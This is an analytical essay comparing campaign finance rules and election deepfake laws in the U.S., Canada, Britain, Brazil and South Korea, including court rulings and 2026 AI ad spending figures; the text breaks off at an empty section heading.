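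Ballot measures are the other gap in the ban on foreign money. In 2018 the Australian mining company Sandfire and its North American subsidiary gave $287,857 to two committees in Montana that opposed an initiative for stricter mine permits. MultiState (2021) reported that the FEC dismissed a complaint about the gifts by four votes to two because it read "election" in the statute to mean an election of candidates. Weintraub disagreed with that reading in *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Ellen L. Weintraub*, and pointed out that the subsidiary had no revenue in the United States, only an interest in a possible mine. She also warned that the decision was not "open season", since the ban could still cover a measure about voting rules or one closely tied to a candidate.

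States have moved quickly to fill this gap. Ballotpedia's *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns* lists 19 states with bans, nine of which acted in 2025. *Ban Foreign Funding in Ballot Propositions* (DeVore, 2026), an advocacy paper from Texas, counts 27 states that restrict foreign individuals, foreign corporations or both. It also cites one group that spent $130 million over ten years.

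These laws have done better in court when they restrict only foreigners than when they also restrict American companies with foreign shareholders. Ohio's 2024 law covers foreign nationals, including permanent residents, whom federal law doesn't restrict. The Sixth Circuit's *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership et al. v. Yost et al* (2025) found that a challenge to it would probably fail, and the challengers dropped their suit two months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Challenge to Ohio's Ban on Foreign Campaign Donations Is Dropped* (2025). Maine's voters went further in 2023 and barred spending by American companies in which a foreign government owned as little as 5 percent. An appeals court kept that law on hold in July 2025, as the Maine Ethics Commission reported. In 2026 a judge permanently blocked important parts of it, according to *Free Speech For People's Statement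 on the Federal District Court* (Erikson, 2026), from a group that supports the law.

Money that passes through an American nonprofit is hard to classify. Missouri requires anyone giving a ballot committee more than $2,000 to affirm that they have not received more than $10,000 from barred sources in recent years. The Missouri Times' *Freedom Principle MO files complaint alleging campaign finance violations* describes a complaint alleging that two committees took $600,000 from a nonprofit fund that had money from barred sources. The allegation is unproved, but it illustrates the enforcement problem. The state can punish a false affirmation, but investigators still have to examine the nonprofit's books to find out whether it is false.

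### The pay-to-play rule for investment advisers

Elected officials help choose the firms that manage public pension funds, and executives at those firms used to give to the officials' campaigns. New York's former state comptroller, Alan Hevesi, pleaded guilty in 2010 to taking gifts in return for pension business. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, adopted a rule under which a firm can lose its fees from a pension fund if its executives give to officials who influence the fund's choice of firms.

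The SEC's pay-to-play rule still lets an investment adviser's executives donate to officials. But if an executive gives more than $350 to an official who can influence the hiring of advisers, or more than $150 if she cannot vote for that official, her firm may not take fees from the official's pension fund for two years. The SEC does not have to prove that the firm got anything in return. A firm can also lose business over a gift that a new employee made before it hired her. In the first case, in 2014, a Pennsylvania firm called TL Ventures paid almost $300,000 over gifts of $4,500. Most of the payment was fees it should not have taken.

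Such a penalty leads firms to enforce the rule themselves. Their compliance staff check political gifts in advance, because one careless donation could cost far more than any FEC fine. One appeals court upheld an older version of the rule for municipal bond dealers in 1995 and a version for brokers in 2019. The judges accepted a narrow limit on people who do business with the government. Those people can still speak, volunteer and give small sums.

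The older bond rule also offers some of the best evidence that any campaign finance rule reduced the harm it aimed at. Butler, Fauver and Mortal (2009), in *Corruption, Political Connections, and Municipal Finance*, compared underwriters' fees before and after the rule took effect in 1994. Fees were significantly higher before the rule, but only when officials chose the underwriter by negotiation. A general fall in fees would also have appeared where firms competed by sealed bid and a friendly official could do little to help, but fees there had not been higher before the rule.

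Many bond firms instead hired politically connected consultants to win business, and in 2005 the industry's regulator banned payments to outside solicitors. Gifts to super PACs are still allowed, because the SEC's rule does not treat them as gifts to the official unless the firm is using them to get around the rule. An investment executive can therefore still spend $10 million on a Senate race, so the rule protects pension funds much better than it protects elections.

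### Sponsor notices and broadcasters' files

Since the 1920s, American law has required broadcasters to announce who paid for an advertisement. Since 2002, stations have also had to keep a public file on political advertising by candidates and by groups that address national issues. The file records who asked to buy time, when the advertisement ran, what it cost and who runs the sponsoring group. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in *McConnell*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began moving the files online in 2012, and the online files now cover television, radio, cable and satellite.

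The political file makes spending public sooner than almost any other disclosure rule. A station normally has to post a purchase within about a day, so reporters can see the advertising of a super PAC that appears late in a campaign before the vote, even if its donors aren't disclosed until December. Broadcasters also have little reason to conceal purchases, and they need the FCC to renew their licences. In 2020 the FCC settled with six large radio companies that had fallen behind with their files, requiring plans to comply but imposing no fines.

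The file is often more useful for its speed than for its contents. A sponsor called Affordable Chicago Now satisfies the rule just by giving that name. In 2014 the FCC dismissed complaints that asked it to require stations to name the main donors behind super PACs. Streaming services, which took nearly 30 percent of the advertising spending that the Wesleyan Media Project had tracked by the spring of 2026, have no equivalent duty.

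A sponsor may even benefit from a name that means nothing to viewers. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler showed participants in an experiment the same kind of attack from different sponsors. Unknown groups' advertisements worked better than candidates' own, but telling participants about a group's donors reduced the advantage. A sponsor notice is easy to defend in court and cheap to enforce, but it does not remove the main attraction of an unfamiliar committee.

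### Laws that name the original donor

Alaska and Arizona have tried to get the real donors named in political advertisements. Under a law Alaska's voters approved in 2020, anyone who gives more than $2,000 a year to a group that spends independently on candidates must report the gift and its true source within 24 hours, and advertisements must identify the largest donors. A contributor who misreports the source can be penalized up to the full amount of the gift, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Smith v. Helzer*. A penalty that large is much harder to treat as a business cost than the FEC's settlements with the 527 groups.

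Alaska's donor disclosure law has so far survived in court and at the polls. In *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the law while a challenge went ahead, though that was not a final ruling. In November 2026, Alaskans rejected a measure that would have repealed both the law and ranked-choice voting, by 53.5 to 46.5 percent in unofficial results (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Ranked-choice voting got most of the attention, so the result is weak evidence of how voters see donor disclosure.

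Arizona's dark money law passed in 2022 with 72 percent of the vote, according to KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court upholds voter-approved dark money law* (2026). It applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide races, or $25,000 in others. If a donor gives $100,000 to one nonprofit, which passes it to another that buys advertising, the second nonprofit must tell its contributors that it may use their money for campaign media. It must then wait 21 days before doing so unless they agree sooner, and they can opt out. Its report must name the original donor and the intermediary, and its advertisements must list the three largest original donors.

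In *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the Arizona Supreme Court upheld the law's main design by four votes to three, but it also pointed out a gap. A nonprofit that gives money to another has to identify the people behind that money only if the recipient asks in writing, and nothing expressly requires the recipient to ask. A recipient that prefers not to know may be able to report a nonprofit's name where a person's should be. The state's clean elections commission can demand the underlying records, so this may be a risky way to hide a donor, and the commission could try to close the gap by rule.

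The dissenting justices worried that the law would expose people with no political aim. In one of their examples, a woman gives $5,100 to her church over a year. The church passes the money to a charity, which passes it to a group advertising against cooperation with immigration officers. The state then publishes her name, address and employer as a backer of a campaign she opposes. According to *Arizona Supreme Court upholds dark money law* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2026), the majority admitted that the law does not specify who must tell such distant donors about their right to opt out. Tracing money further back exposes more donors who conceal themselves by giving through other groups, but also more people who never meant to fund a campaign.

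The challengers to Arizona's law may still win in part. The justices let two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors argue in a lower court that disclosure would expose them in particular to harassment. Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona's 'dark money' law faces challenge from Republican lawmakers* describes a separate suit by Republican legislative leaders. Federal judges have been less receptive to vaguer fears. The FEC's summary of *McDonald v. FEC* reports that an appeals court dismissed a donor's challenge to federal disclosure because the harm he feared was speculative.

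There is no good evidence yet from either state on whether donors disclose more or give elsewhere. Both laws cover only the state's own elections, so a donor who wants privacy can spend on a federal race in Arizona without meeting these requirements.

### Matching funds and vouchers

Public funding adds money to campaigns instead of blocking it. New York City has matched small gifts since the late 1980s. It now pays eight dollars for each dollar of the first $250 that a resident gives to a participating candidate for mayor, so a $10 gift is worth $90. Participating candidates accept a cap on their spending.

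There is good evidence that the programme broadens who gives. *Donor Diversity Through Public Matching Funds* (Genn, Iyer, Malbin and colleagues, 2012) compared small donors to New York City Council candidates, whose gifts the city matched, with small donors to State Assembly candidates in the city, whose gifts were not matched. Small donors to council candidates lived in almost 90 percent of the city's census block groups, compared with about 30 percent for small donors to assembly candidates. Both groups of candidates were asking the same New Yorkers for money, so differences between cities cannot explain the gap, but council races may interest more neighbourhoods.

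Seattle gives residents four $25 vouchers that they can donate to candidates, though most residents don't use them. Washington's Supreme Court upheld the programme in 2019. *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) compares Seattle with similar West Coast cities and estimates that vouchers raised the number of donors by about 350 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent.

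None of this stops outside spending. In 2019 Amazon put about $1.5 million into a business committee's campaign for Seattle council candidates, most of whom lost. In the 2025 Democratic primary for mayor of New York, a super PAC supporting Andrew Cuomo spent more than $20 million, and Zohran Mamdani beat him with a campaign funded largely by small donations and public matching funds. La Raja and Schaffner's figures for Arizona, Maine and Minnesota suggest that capping the spending of publicly funded candidates may even attract independent spending, because the favoured candidate can no longer raise more money.

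Arizona tried to protect its publicly funded candidates by giving them extra money when opponents or outside groups spent heavily against them. The Supreme Court struck this down five to four in 2011, ruling that it penalised the opponents' speech. The challengers included the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, which is also fighting the state's donor disclosure law.

Matching funds also make evasion more profitable. In New York, a $250 contribution from a false donor can bring in $2,000 of public money. In 2013 a jury convicted two associates of John Liu, the city comptroller, over straw donors to his campaign for mayor. The city's Campaign Finance Board refused him matching funds several weeks before the primary. It could act in time because it only had to decline the campaign's request for public money.

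### Spending caps in Canada and Britain

Canada caps what outside groups, which it calls third parties, can spend on election advertising. A law passed in 2000 set the limit at C$150,000 nationally and C$3,000 in any one district, rising with inflation. It also banned groups from splitting up to multiply their allowance. Stephen Harper, who then led a conservative advocacy group and later became prime minister, sued. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the caps by six votes to three. It accepted the argument that spending limits keep wealthy voices from drowning out others, which the US Supreme Court had rejected in *Buckley*.

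At first the cap applied only during the official campaign. In 2015 the election date was known in advance, and groups for and against Harper's government advertised without limit in the months before the campaign. Parliament responded in 2018 by adding a second cap for the summer before a scheduled election. In 2019 a third party could spend about C$1 million in that period and C$512,000 during the campaign. A Canadian billionaire like Musk who wanted to spend $10 million on independent advertising could not lawfully do so at election time, but could still start earlier in the year.

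Such a repair can go too far, as one did in Ontario. The legislature extended a C$600,000 cap on political advertising from the six months before an election to the twelve months before, without raising the amount. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the extended cap, five to four, because it let parties drown out everyone else for most of a year and so interfered with citizens' right to an informed vote.

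Britain also caps spending by third parties, and it bans paid political advertising on television and radio. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for prosecuting an anti-abortion campaigner, Phyllis Bowman, under a law that let a third party spend only £5 on promoting or opposing a local candidate. Parliament later raised the limit to £500. In 2013 the same court upheld the broadcasting ban by nine votes to eight.

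The clearest recorded case of a campaign getting around a British spending cap is from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, could spend up to £7 million. Near the end it paid about £675,000 for advertising by BeLeave, a youth group with its own allowance. The Electoral Commission decided that the two groups had worked to a common plan, so the money counted towards Vote Leave's limit. Two years after the vote, it fined Vote Leave £61,000. Vote Leave had broken the cap rather than legally avoided it, but splitting a campaign costs little, and the fine was less than a tenth of the disputed sum. A simpler problem is that the ban on broadcast political advertising does not cover online advertising.

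### What the more durable rules share

The pay-to-play rule and the broadcasters' files place the duty on a business that has something to lose besides the election. An adviser depends on pension fees and a station on its licence, and both will still be operating after the vote, unlike W Spann LLC or most late super PACs. The choice of business still matters, since stations comply partly because they have no stake in hiding a sponsor. A company that shared its customer's wish for secrecy might behave more like a shell company.

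These rules also rely on facts that an official can check quickly, such as the size of a gift or the date of a purchase. The SEC doesn't have to determine what an executive intended, while the FEC had to decide whether a web page amounted to a request. The magic words were easy to check too, but that made them easy to avoid, because an advertiser can replace "vote against" with "call" at no cost. A simple test works best when it relies on a fact that is hard to change, such as whether an adviser has a pension fund as a client.

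In American courts, rules that require disclosure or provide public money have done better than rules that cap spending, mostly because of *Buckley*. Canada's spending caps have stood for more than twenty years under a constitution that also protects free expression. A rule's record in American courts is therefore poor evidence of whether it reduces the conduct it targets. The disclosure rules that survived, for example, have not stopped the growth of secret money.

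The more durable rules also had someone to fix them when people found ways around them. Bond regulators banned paid solicitors and Canada's Parliament added its summer cap, while the FEC's commissioners deadlocked. But expanding a rule carries legal risk. Ontario lost in court after extending an accepted restriction to more months, as did Maine after extending one to more companies. *NRSC v. FEC* has increased that risk in the United States.

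Perhaps none of these features matters much, and some rules lasted because little was at stake. A donor loses almost nothing by obeying the pay-to-play rule, since the money can go to a super PAC instead, and a sponsor loses little when a station records an uninformative name. The ban on foreign spending stopped flyers in Central Park but let money through in Montana, where a company had a mine to protect. Limits on gifts to candidates may look weak mainly because control of the Senate is worth so much to the people they restrict.

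The bond rule is the best evidence against this explanation. Underwriters' fees were large, firms had been giving heavily to win the business, and the extra fees disappeared where officials could play favourites. Canada's caps also apply where control of a national government is at stake. But Canadian parties' spending is capped too, which makes outside groups' advertising less valuable as a way to keep up with rivals, so the stakes are not equal in that comparison either.

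## What AI election rules cover, and what they leave out

Most rules on AI in elections depend on facts that are easy to change, unlike the most durable campaign finance rules. Whoever makes a video largely controls how real it looks and how soon before the election it appears. The rules also vary so much between states that sharing a clip can be a crime in Minnesota but require no label in a state without a law.

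### State laws

Thirty-one US states have passed election deepfake laws, and 29 had them in effect in August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. The exceptions are California and Hawaii, which lost in court. AB 2355 still requires California's political committees to print the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", as quoted in WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

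The bans on election deepfakes in Maryland, Minnesota and Texas differ in scope. Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the sharer knew or should have known it was fake, lacked the consent of the person shown, and intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 the legislature extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts. It also made state and local candidates who break the law lose the nomination or office. Maryland's ban applies all year. Texas's applies only in the 30 days before an election and, as passed in 2019, covers only video, so it would not cover a faked phone call from a candidate.

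The remaining 26 states allow deepfakes that carry a notice. (MultiState's count puts Oregon among the bans, but Oregon's 2024 law requires disclosure.) MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* shows how much the notice rules differ. Some states prescribe the wording and type size, while others require only some kind of statement. Colorado also requires the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, to record which tool made the deepfake and when. Some states require a notice on any ad that uses AI, and others only if the result could deceive a reasonable person. Some hold distributors liable only if they meant to deceive, while others also do so if they should have known the content was fake. Most states exempt news organisations and platforms.

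In Montana and Virginia, a candidate imitated in an ad can also sue over the use of her face or voice, much as a company can sue over its trademark, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Some states with similar laws exempt political campaigns, which removes most of the laws' value in an election.

### Federal law

Congress has passed one deepfake law, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, not campaign advertising. Before the midterms, House Democrats planned to push an election bill in 2027 if they won the chamber, Axios reported.

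The closest thing to a federal rule on AI in elections is an interpretive rule the FEC issued in September 2024. Public Citizen had petitioned for a regulation on deepfakes, but the commissioners declined to write one and instead explained how an existing statute applies. The statute bars federal candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and it bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC says the statute applies whether or not the impostor uses AI.

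The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers little of what voters see. An independent super PAC is not a candidate's agent, so only the ban's fundraising provision applies to it. A candidate who releases a fake video of an opponent can argue that the ad does not pretend to come from anyone else, because it ends with "paid for by" and the name of the candidate's own campaign. Without a quorum, the FEC also could not have penalised anyone during the midterm campaign.

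### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, writes the detailed rules for campaigns and decides cases under them, so the same judges can revise a rule and apply it within a year. The TSE's rules require campaign material made with AI to carry a prominent notice that names the technology. They also ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown agreed to it. The ban covers living, dead and fictitious people, according to a guide from the federal prosecutors' office.

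These two rules overlap. The election lawyers Coura, de Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that separating them made sense when a deepfake meant altering an existing video. AI models now produce the same result with no original video, so it is unclear whether a clip only needs a label or is illegal even with one.

The court amended the rules in March 2026. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or other public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label. AI services may not recommend or rank candidates, even if a user asks. If a complainant would find it too hard to prove that a video is fake, a judge can require the person responsible for it to show how they used AI to make it. The rules exempt private messages that people send consensually to one another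 or to restricted groups.

In December 2023, South Korea's National Assembly banned making or sharing AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election if they are hard to tell from real ones, even if they are labelled. Before that period, campaigns may use such material with a label. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, roughly $35,000. Campaigns had used AI-generated material openly before the ban. In the 2022 presidential race, the winning candidate, Yoon Suk-yeol, had a campaign that answered voters' questions through an AI avatar of him.

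South Korea's election commission counted 388 violations around the 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 around the 2025 presidential election, and had the posts deleted in most cases. The increase does not show whether the ban works, because cheaper tools and a more thorough search by officials would both raise the count even if the ban deterred many people.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | When it applies |
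|---|---|---|---|
| Notice laws in 26 US states | Campaigns and committees in some, anyone who pays for or distributes an ad in others | Usually realistic AI media without a notice | Mostly the last 90 days |
| Bans in Maryland, Minnesota and Texas | Generally anyone | Realistic deepfakes meant to deceive voters or influence the result | All year in Maryland, 90 days in Minnesota, 30 days in Texas |
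| California's AB 2355 | Political committees | Ads that AI made or substantially altered | All year |
| FEC interpretive rule | Federal candidates and their agents, and anyone raising money | Posing as another candidate or party | All year |
| Brazil's electoral court rules | Campaigns, platforms and AI services | Notices on AI campaign material, and a ban on deepfakes | Throughout the campaign, with a blackout around the vote |
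| South Korea's ban | Anyone | AI media for campaigning that is hard to tell from real | Ban for the last 90 days, notice before that |

### Why California lost

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without saying so, and Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it. When Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 that September, Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Other plaintiffs followed, including X and The Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

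AB 2839 banned realistic fake media that showed a candidate doing or saying something she had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her chances. It also covered fake media about election officials and voting machines. Anyone who received such content could sue, even over a repost. Satire was legal only if it carried a notice in large type.

In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against the law in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, but he objected to how the law pursued that interest.

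His first objection was that the law treated speech differently depending on its viewpoint and speaker. It punished fake videos that hurt a candidate but not ones that helped her, and it let candidates and broadcasters use deceptive media with a notice while banning other speakers from using it. In American law, a rule on speech that depends on the topic, viewpoint or speaker must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Few laws pass this test, which lawyers call strict scrutiny.

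The judge ruled against AB 2839 because narrower laws were possible. California could have banned only lies about when and where to vote, or only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting, or it could have let only the injured candidate sue. It could also have relied on defamation law and fact-checking. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for officials to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the system through which X's users add corrections to posts, and the judge held that California had not shown such measures would fail. He was right to put the burden of proof on the state. But a defamation case usually takes much longer than a campaign, so the existing remedies he listed would mostly come after the vote.

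He also found the law too vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might hurt her with some voters and help her with others, so a satirist could not know in advance whether it was legal. The state's lawyer would not say in court whether the law covered the Harris video.

The judge's treatment of the notice matters most for other states. The notice would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke". AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried the notice, and he objected to that condition. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* wrongly attributes California's defeat to the lack of an exemption. California argued that courts should judge the notice by the more lenient test they use for campaign finance disclosure, but he applied strict scrutiny. If other judges agree, the 26 notice laws will be harder to defend than the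 Supreme Court's eight-to-one support for sponsor disclosure in *Citizens United* would suggest. However, he also criticised California for requiring the notice on satire and candidates' own content but not on deceptive media in general, which leaves some room for a law that applies the same requirement to everyone.

The order bars California's officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs only, though its reasoning is broader. Officials who tried to enforce AB 2839 against anyone else would probably lose, but it is still on the books, and a state court would not have to follow the ruling if a private person sued under the law.

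A federal court struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. The law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and states cannot override it. Congress could remove this conflict by amending Section 230, but it cannot change what the First Amendment allows. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. In their March 2026 brief, the plaintiffs defend the ruling and also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, so California could win on Section 230 and still lose the case.

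Both states have since turned to laws that do not single out elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and requires disclosure of AI-generated images. In July, Hawaii passed a ban on advertising that uses deepfakes of people without their consent, Axios reported. A law that applies to every topic avoids one of the judge's objections, though a political satirist could still challenge Hawaii's.

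### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

Kohls also sued over Minnesota's ban, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's repost of the Harris video. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, refused to grant it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of the opinion.

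The judges held that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not threaten him. Minnesota defines a deepfake as media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The judges reasoned that nobody could reasonably take Kohls's videos as fact because he labels them as parody. Kohls replied that the law would scare other people out of sharing his work, but he had no evidence that it had.

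Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label. She lost because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for in 2023. The judges declined to rule on whether the ban is constitutional, writing that their court "does not sit to dispense guidance" that a case does not require. The ban is in force because of who sued and when, so its survival is not evidence that it would pass the test AB 2839 failed.

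The Eighth Circuit later refused a rehearing. The case was then on hold for possible coordination with a 2025 suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). X's case could be harder for the state, because X carries posts that have no parody label to place them outside the law's scope, and it can rely on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment.

Minnesota has also lost some of its evidence. It submitted two expert declarations arguing that replying to deepfakes is not enough to counteract them, the point on which California's evidence fell short. One expert, Professor Jeff Hancock, used ChatGPT to prepare his declaration, which cited a journal article that did not exist. The trial judge excluded the whole declaration. The state will need better evidence, which it can look for before a final ruling.

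### Fitting content to the wording

Under the Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's law, labeling a video "parody" can keep it outside the law, much as asking viewers to "call" a candidate kept issue ads outside campaign finance rules. Kohls's Harris video is not a deepfake if it carries the label, but arguably is one without it. Users of X reposted the video more than 240,000 times, and a label in a caption is lost when someone downloads the clip and uploads it again. A less scrupulous maker could label a video to stay within the law and count on other people to drop the label.

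The California judge considered the same video but disagreed about the effect of a label. He noted that ordinary people had thought the plaintiffs' satire was real, and concluded that AB 2839 covered it because it lacked the official notice. Minnesota's reading gives satirists more freedom but is also easier to exploit.

Sponsors can also comply with a notice law in a way that few viewers notice. Where a state requires only a statement, the sponsor chooses how small and how brief it is. Legislators cannot fix this simply by requiring a huge notice. The California judge cited an earlier ruling against a health warning that would have taken up 20 percent of an advertisement. Colorado's metadata may help an investigator, but viewers do not see it.

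An exaggerated video, such as Charlie Curran's Batman video, may well change viewers' opinion of the person shown even if it is obviously fake. Such videos fall outside the reasonable-person test, which covers only scenes that viewers would believe happened. Legislators left this gap on purpose, since a law without it would cover political cartoons.

Releasing a deepfake before a law's time window opens is the simplest way to avoid the law, but it does not always protect people who share the clip later. The 90-day window for the 2026 midterms opened on 5 August. If a deepfake came out the day before, Minnesota's law could still apply to someone who shared it again in September, but a law that covered only the original publication would not.

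In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video that fell into several of these gaps. It showed a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying of the government shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera. The video carried a small AI notice in a corner and came out more than a year before the midterms, in which Schumer was not a candidate. A law would not have covered it if the law applied only in the 90 days before an election, only to depictions of people on the ballot, or only to media without an AI notice. Even a ban on showing people saying things they never said would have led to a dispute, because the quotation was real.

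Avoiding the magic words by swapping one verb for another changed an ad's legal status but not its message. A parody label that viewers actually see does change the message, because it tells them the recording is fake, and most notice laws require nothing more. Of these methods, the true parallels are notices that nobody reads and clips released a few days early, because they leave voters with the same false impression they would have had without the rule.

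### The Bolsonaro avatar

Brazil's ban on deepfakes has no exemption for parody or labelled content, but a campaign found another limit to what it covers. Former president Jair Bolsonaro was sentenced to 27 years for leading a coup attempt. In July 2026 he was under house arrest, and a court order barred him from communicating with the public. On 25 July his party held its national convention in São Paulo to nominate his son Flávio, a senator, for president against Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

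A giant AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro addressed the crowd for 46 seconds. It first told them they were watching a simulation of his image and voice, Stan (2026) reported in *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*. It then said he had been jailed and silenced by an arbitrary decision, and asked supporters to receive his son Flávio "with open arms" as their candidate.

Lula's coalition complained to the electoral court that this was an illegal use of AI and campaigning before the official start in mid-August, and asked for the video to be taken down. Flávio's side answered that a clearly labelled simulation is not a deepfake and that a party convention is not advertising. Flávio's first argument is weak on the text of the rules, which ban deepfakes that favour a candidate as well as those that harm one. TSE judgments from May 2026 quote that wording. In the same month,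 the TSE unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a 2024 candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, against a penalty for a deepfake.

The judges disagreed for weeks about how to define a deepfake. André Mendonça, the court's vice-president, proposed judging material only by whether it was lifelike enough to pass for an authentic record, whatever tool produced it (Ribeiro 2026, *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*). The avatar had also caused tension between two courts. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, warned that it could breach the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest, while the electoral court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suggested that AI material was acceptable if it did no harm (Stanciuc 2026, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*).

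The electoral court ruled on 1 September (TVT News, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro*, 2026). By five votes to two, the judges defined a deepfake as highly realistic synthetic content that creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or statements, and held that the ban applies only when someone uses it as electoral advertising. By four to three, they decided not to fine Flávio. Nunes Marques, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that the convention was an event for party members, that streaming it online did not automatically make it advertising aimed at the electorate, and that the avatar had not explicitly asked for votes. The dissenters thought the synthetic video should count as advertising whether or not it asked for votes.

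The label therefore did not decide the case. The majority relied on a distinction very close to the one in *Buckley*. Brazilian law lets politicians promote themselves before the campaign starts as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes, and Brazilian election lawyers call the forbidden phrases *palavras mágicas*, or magic words. Asking a crowd to receive a candidate with open arms conveys "vote for Flávio" about as well as "Call Bill Yellowtail" conveyed "vote against him" in Montana.

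The majority has a reasonable case. A convention is where a party chooses its candidate, and an electoral court should be slow to police what members show one another. Everyone in the hall knew that Bolsonaro was not there, and the avatar had just said so. But the event was also a campaign launch, and the party streamed it publicly. The ruling gives other parties a workable way to use a synthetic endorsement, by showing it at the convention, streaming it, and leaving out the request for votes. Using the same clip in advertising after mid-August would be much riskier.

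More than 50 pending cases could depend on the definition, including some over simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The simulated endorsements easily meet the definition if they appeared in campaign advertising. An invented poll does not imitate anybody, so a complainant would have to rely on the separate rules against false information.

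The court acted against AI content on both sides of politics. In August the judges unanimously upheld Mendonça's partial interim order over an Instagram post about Flávio, which Lindbergh Farias, a deputy from Lula's party, had published. The TSE decision cites the labelling rules. Mendonça later voted against fining Flávio, so he seems to have been more willing to enforce the duty to label than the ban.

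Of the rules for the 4 October vote, the 72-hour blackout leaves the least room for argument about how realistic a video is, because a judge needs to know only when someone published it and whether AI made it. But the blackout covers only new content, so a campaign could publish a labelled video on the fourth day before the vote and leave it up. It also exempts private messages, although WhatsApp and Telegram are the main channels for political content in Brazil. The Rio Times quotes researcher Erick Beyruth warning that the text makes these services look immune to electoral rules. Election lawyer Alberto Rollo welcomed the power to shift the burden of proof, but told the paper that even forensic analysis often cannot establish with certainty that AI altered a video. Judges may therefore be unable to settle some disputes before the campaign ends.

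## AI political ads from super PACs, consultants and paid creators

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which sponsors spent heavily on AI advertising, and so the first real test of the state notice laws and bans. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which searched for ads with AI notices, followed news reports of AI ads, and looked for synthetic images and deepfakes among the ads it already tracks. Its cost estimates for each ad come from AdImpact, a firm that monitors political advertising.

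| Published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads without an AI notice | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 15 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% | 81% |

The May row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's first count (2026), and the September row from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October row covers spending through 11 October. Its total comes from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the details. The project had found less than $50,000 in AI ad spending in the 2024 cycle.

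After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million total comes from a Poynter article, and its comparison with 2024 suggests that it continues Wesleyan's series. The Wesleyan project had published no final count by late November.

These sums are still small next to total political ad spending, which passed $7 billion in late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Even the $187 million is less than 3 percent of that. But spending on the AI ads in the October count averaged more than $600,000 per ad, so they were not mainly cheap clips that campaigns posted hoping they would spread.

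### What the count misses

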